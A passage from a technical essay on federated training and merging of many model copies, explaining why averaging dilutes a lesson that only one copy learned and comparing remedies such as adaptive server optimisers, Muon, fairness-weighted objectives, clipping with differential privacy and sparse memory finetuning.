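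With long local training, the developer therefore has to apply the extra weight at the server. If one of 1,000 copies counts c times as much as each of the others, its share of the average is c/(c + 999). In the two-answer example, the lesson needs a strength above one third to change the most likely answer, so c has to be about 500. Everything else that this copy learned would then also get a third of the weight in the average.

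### Larger and normalised steps

The server could instead scale up the whole average. The table is for 10,000 copies whose updates have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

| What the server applies | Size of one copy's lesson | Length of the whole step |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Average rescaled to length 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 100 |

In every row, the lesson is a hundredth as long as the whole step, because a single multiplier enlarges the rest of the step by the same factor. The second method is limited further when the copies' updates share a component. With a mean cosine of 0.01 between updates, the average already has a length of about 0.1, so rescaling it to length 1 enlarges the lesson only tenfold.

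Charles and colleagues tested such rules in federated training. They tuned the server's step size for 50 copies per round, then raised it for larger groups. Linear scaling raises the step size in proportion to the number of copies, so each copy's contribution keeps its size. On handwritten characters, this brought no real gain in accuracy with 100 copies per round and made training collapse with more, even though the server capped the length of each update.

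Square-root scaling makes the step only four times as large when there are 16 times as many copies, so each lesson keeps a quarter of its former strength. Training did not collapse. Accuracy on new data rose for CIFAR-100 images but fell for text from Shakespeare's plays. On handwriting and forum posts, accuracy rose slightly for some group sizes and fell for the largest.

Charles and colleagues also tried rescaling the average to a fixed length in every round, without retuning any step sizes. This improved training accuracy for most tasks and group sizes, including all but the largest groups on forum posts. On handwriting, accuracy was slightly lower at every group size. All these scores measure overall accuracy, so they show whether larger steps speed up training but give no direct evidence about rare lessons.

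### A separate step size for each weight

Adagrad and Adam are optimisers that record how much each weight has been changing and take relatively larger steps on weights that rarely change. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, moved this idea to the server. For each weight, the server keeps m, a running average of the averaged changes, and v, a running average of their squares. It then moves the weight by

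η × m / (√v + τ)

where η is the step size and τ is a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. (Adagrad adds up the squares instead of averaging them.)

A problem with two weights shows how using only the sign of each average change can preserve a rare lesson. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem of this kind, in which each weight has its own loss, ½w², and the total multiplies each loss by how often its case occurs. Suppose 999 of 1,000 copies meet the first case, one meets the second, and both weights start at 1. With a step size of 1, plain gradient descent brings weight 1 almost to zero in a single step but needs 693 steps to bring weight 2 halfway there. A step size above about 2 makes weight 1 overshoot zero by more each time, so scaling up all the changes equally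 can't do much better than halve the 693 steps. If the server instead uses only the sign of each average change and moves every weight by 0.01 per step, both weights are halfway to zero after 50 steps.

This works because the rare lesson has a weight to itself. Suppose instead that the common lesson raises both weights by 1, while the rare lesson raises weight 1 by 1 and lowers weight 2 by 1. The average change is then +1.000 for weight 1 and +0.998 for weight 2, and only the 0.002 difference reflects the rare lesson. If the server divides each change by its own size, both become +1, so the adaptive rule removes a lesson that plain averaging only dilutes. The rare lesson can emerge later, once the copies have learned the common one and stopped pushing both weights up. With Adagrad, the steps on these two weights would still be small by then, because its sums of squares never shrink.

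The constant τ also limits how much the method can help. Suppose every copy changes one weight by 0.01 in each round, and a single copy in 1,000 changes another weight by 0.01. Averaging makes the second change a thousandth as large as the first. With τ = 0.001, a value that worked well on nearly all of Reddi and colleagues' tasks, the adaptive step reduces this ratio from 1,000 to about 90. A smaller τ would reduce it further, but would also enlarge changes to weights that no copy's lesson depends on.

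Noise within a single weight is another limit. Suppose one copy learns a rare lesson that changes a weight by 1, while the other 999 copies each change that weight by about 0.1 at random. After averaging, the lesson contributes 0.001 and the noise contributes about 0.003 in either direction. Changing the divisor scales both equally, so the noise is still about three times as large as the lesson.

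Reddi and colleagues tested the method on Stack Overflow posts, where rare words are common as a group but each appears in few users' data. One model predicted a post's tags, and the other predicted its next word. The first column gives the share of correct tags among the model's five best guesses.

| Server's rule | Tag prediction | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 30.0% | 19.5% |
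| Averaging with momentum | 36.9% | 23.8% |
| Adam | 65.8% | 25.2% |

Adagrad scored slightly higher still on tags, at 67.1%. In the simple tag model, every word has its own weights, and adaptive steps accounted for most of the improvement. In the next-word model, a recurrent network whose words share many weights, momentum alone provided three quarters of the gain. We would expect this difference from the two-weight examples. However, the scores cover all posts, and the server averaged only 10 users per round for tags and 50 for words, which diluted each user's update much less than averaging across a large fleet would.

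### What happens to rare classes

Kunstner and colleagues directly measured how well a model learns rare cases, though in ordinary training. They trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and sorted the words by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, but Adam made progress on all of them.

They then built a more extreme test from images of handwritten digits. Half the images came from the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each. The other half came from about 10,000 new classes with five images each, which they made by adding a barcode to the corner of existing images. Plain gradient descent learned the common half but made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both. Every step used all the images, so the difference was not caused by rare classes being absent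 from some batches.

Another of their experiments separated the two effects in the two-weight example. Using only the sign of each weight's gradient helped the rare classes more than rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length, and performed about as well as Adam. Counting rare classes more heavily in the loss also helped plain gradient descent, but it changes the goal the model is trained for.

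Kunstner and colleagues note that when all the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, plain gradient descent learns common and rare classes equally fast. Each example then gets no help from the others in its class. Rare lessons are therefore at a disadvantage mainly because examples of a common lesson reinforce one another.

These experiments measured how well the model fitted its training data. With five images per class, a good fit may just be memorisation. Training also used every rare example many times, which a single merge does not do.

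### Giving every direction the same strength

Adaptive steps fail in the second two-weight example because they treat each weight separately, while the lessons are combinations of weights. Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices. It splits a matrix's gradient into separate directions and gives them all the same strength, much as Horoi and colleagues did with DiLoCo's averaged updates.

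*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this should help with rare facts. In the paper's simplified model, a matrix stores each fact as the product of two vectors, one for the question and one for the answer. The gradient is also made of these products, and facts that appear more often contribute stronger ones. Making the strengths equal removes the advantage of common facts.

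Once Muon has learned the best-learned fact almost perfectly, it has provably learned the worst-learned one nearly as well. With plain gradient descent, the probability the model gives the worst-learned fact falls towards zero as the number of facts grows. A simplified Adam matches Muon when different facts use different weights, but can learn some facts much less well than others when facts share weights. The proof assumes that the facts' vectors are at right angles to one another and that the optimiser has the exact, noise-free gradient.

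Wang and colleagues also trained a model with 160 million weights on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned about the people who appeared often almost perfectly with either Muon or Adam, but it learned about the rare ones faster and more evenly with Muon. Most of the advantage remained when they used Muon only for the matrices thought to store facts, which supports their explanation.

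Assuming an exact gradient is a serious limitation for a large fleet. After a single round, most of the weak directions in the average may be noise or fragments of other copies' updates, and Muon would enlarge those too. In the Iso-C tests described earlier, equalising directions made merged models worse than their base model, which suggests that this happens. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns also has only 4,096 separate directions, so a million copies' lessons cannot each have their own direction.

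### More weight for copies the model serves badly

Other rules keep the directions of the updates but change how much each copy counts. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) train the model to do as well as possible on whichever mixture of the copies' data it handles worst. They question whether training should target the average over all the training data, because the devices that take part in training may not be the ones that people use most.

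One of their examples has two equally large groups that answer the same yes-or-no question. Group 1 always answers yes, and group 2 answers yes half the time. A model trained on the average gives yes a probability of 75%, for a loss of 0.29 on group 1 and 0.84 on group 2. The worst-case rule moves the probability to 50%, where both losses are 0.69. Group 1's loss more than doubles, while group 2's falls only a little because its answers are random. A high loss can mean that the model has missed a lesson or that there is nothing to learn, and the worst-case rule treats both cases the same way.

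A softer version comes from Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. If Fₖ is the shared model's loss on copy k's data, their objective multiplies that copy's gradient by

Fₖ^q

This method is ordinary averaging when q = 0 and approaches the worst-case rule when q is very large. If one copy in 1,000 has ten times the loss of the others, its share of the total weight is 0.1% with q = 0, 1% with q = 1, 9% with q = 2 and 50% with q = 3. In experiments, the method reduced the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average, with about the same mean accuracy. Averaging more copies per round is not a substitute, because Charles and colleagues found that, beyond a certain group size, it barely changed the gap between the users with the highest and lowest accuracy.

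Giving more weight to copies with a higher average loss helps when the model does badly across a device's data, but it does little when the model makes a single serious mistake. Suppose a copy has 999 examples with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 5. Its average loss is only about 5% higher than that of a copy with a loss of 0.1 on every example, so even q = 2 gives it about 10% more weight. To protect the lesson, the developer would have to calculate the loss on that kind of case separately.

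One copy may also have too little data to support such a rule. When there are very many copies, Mohri and colleagues recommend applying the rule to clusters of copies instead of individual ones. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) does the same, because the theoretical guarantee depends on the copy with the fewest examples, and a phone typically has only a few hundred. Clustering makes the rule more reliable, but a lesson that only one copy has learned is again one among many within its cluster.

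### Clipping and differential privacy

Clipping, which caps the length of each update, makes it harder to keep a lesson that only one copy has learned. If a copy returns an update ten times as long as the limit, perhaps because its developer gave a serious mistake a high weight in the loss, clipping cuts the update's influence to a tenth of what it would have been. The same limit stops a faulty copy from dominating a round.

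The effect of clipping also depends on whether the limit applies to the whole update or to each layer separately. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) describes a per-layer version that, in its simplest form, gives each of m layers a limit of S/√m, where S is the limit for the whole update. With 25 layers, a lesson that sits entirely in one layer can keep a length of at most S/5, while one spread evenly over all the layers can keep S.

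McMahan and colleagues clip updates as part of user-level differential privacy, a guarantee that the trained model would be almost the same without any one user's data. As in Google's keyboard experiment, the server also adds random noise to the average. Formally, if a set of possible outcomes has probability P without the user, its probability with the user is at most

e^ε × P + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. They intended the model to learn language that many users share without memorising what any one of them wrote.

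In their main experiment, they trained a next-word model on text from 763,430 users. Ordinary federated averaging with 100 users per round reached 17.5% accuracy. The private version reached the same accuracy with ε = 4.6, but it needed 5,000 users per round and about 60 times as much computation. They calculate that with 100 million users, the same training would give ε = 1.2.

The guarantee limits how likely the model is to learn a rare lesson. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of learning a correction without the one user who discovered it. Including that user can raise the chance to at most about 0.33% with ε = 1.2, or about 10% with ε = 4.6.

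The size of the noise shows how the method separates common lessons from individual ones. In the main experiment, one user's clipped update could move the average by at most 15/5,000 = 0.003, and the noise along any direction was also about 0.003 per round. A typical user took part in about 33 of the 5,000 rounds. If the same lesson filled that user's whole update every time, it would add up to about 0.1, while the noise would accumulate to about 0.2. Ten users with the same lesson would reach 1.0 and stand out clearly. (This ignores later training, which would correct some of the noise.)

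An operator that gives each customer this guarantee therefore cannot also promise that the fleet will learn from one customer's unique experience. The loss would not show up in the average accuracy, which was the same with and without privacy.

### One copy's correction and one copy's error

None of these rules checks whether a lesson is true. Adaptive steps enlarge updates to weights that rarely change, and fair weighting favours copies with a high loss. A copy that misread an error message or was manipulated by a malicious user can meet both conditions as easily as one that found a real fault, whereas plain averaging dilutes the updates from all three.

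Whether a developer should preserve lone lessons depends on how often they are right. Suppose a fraction r of them are right, a right one is worth b, and a wrong one costs c. Keeping them all pays off if

r × b > (1 − r) × c

If 90% of the rare lessons are right, the developer should keep them unless a wrong lesson does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong lesson probably won't do that much harm in an agent that fixes spelling. It may in an agent that can delete databases, because a false belief that a command is safe could do far more harm than a typical correction does good.

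Checking lessons before the merge changes this calculation more than any averaging rule does. Suppose a developer reruns each copy's case in a test environment, and this check accepts 95% of the right lessons and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 lone lessons, 855 right and 10 wrong ones pass, so keeping them is worthwhile unless a wrong lesson does at least about 85 times as much harm as a right one does good. To rerun a case, the developer needs some record of what happened, and training the shared model on that record several times may be simpler than enlarging one copy's weight update.

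### Storing rare lessons separately

A developer can also store rare lessons outside the averaged weights, for example in notes or adapters like those described at the start. A newer option is to store them in a part of the model that most inputs never reach.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its 22 feed-forward blocks with a memory of a million slots. Each of the memory's four lookup heads reads only 32 slots per token. To teach the model a fact, they found the slots that it read often for that fact but seldom for ordinary text, and trained only the 500 highest-ranked ones.

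Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a separate set of questions to measure forgetting. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with low-rank adapters and by 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well. The sparse memory method trained only selected slots, and training every slot that a fact touched still caused severe forgetting. Sparse memory also forgot less with plain gradient descent than with the version of Adam they used first, so adaptive steps do not always protect rare knowledge.

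Later results are more modest. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues added such a memory to a small Qwen model and trained it on medical exam questions. Exam accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points, and scores on two tests of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original model's. Adapters and full training raised exam accuracy more but caused more forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports little forgetting and finds that the best way to choose slots depends on the task.

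None of these experiments combined several copies. A plain average of many copies' memories would still dilute a lesson that only one copy had learned. Sparse memory would help only with a rule like RAM, which keeps a change at full size if only one copy made it. If each copy learned one fact and changed 500 random slots out of a million, then with 1,000 copies, about 61% of the slots a copy changed would be changed by no other copy. With 10,000 copies, that share would fall below 1%, but a memory of 100 million slots, the upper end of the usual range, would raise it to about 95%. Real copies would change the same slots more often, because similar facts probably use similar slots.

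Separate slots also do not protect a lesson from later training on the same slots. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models 20 facts in sequence and found that whether a model retained a fact depended on how it learned the later ones. These studies mostly test facts, which a developer could keep in a searchable database instead. Lin and colleagues point out that retrieval is much harder for skills such as coding and reasoning, where it isn't obvious which past experience applies. They have not yet tested whether sparse memory can store such skills.
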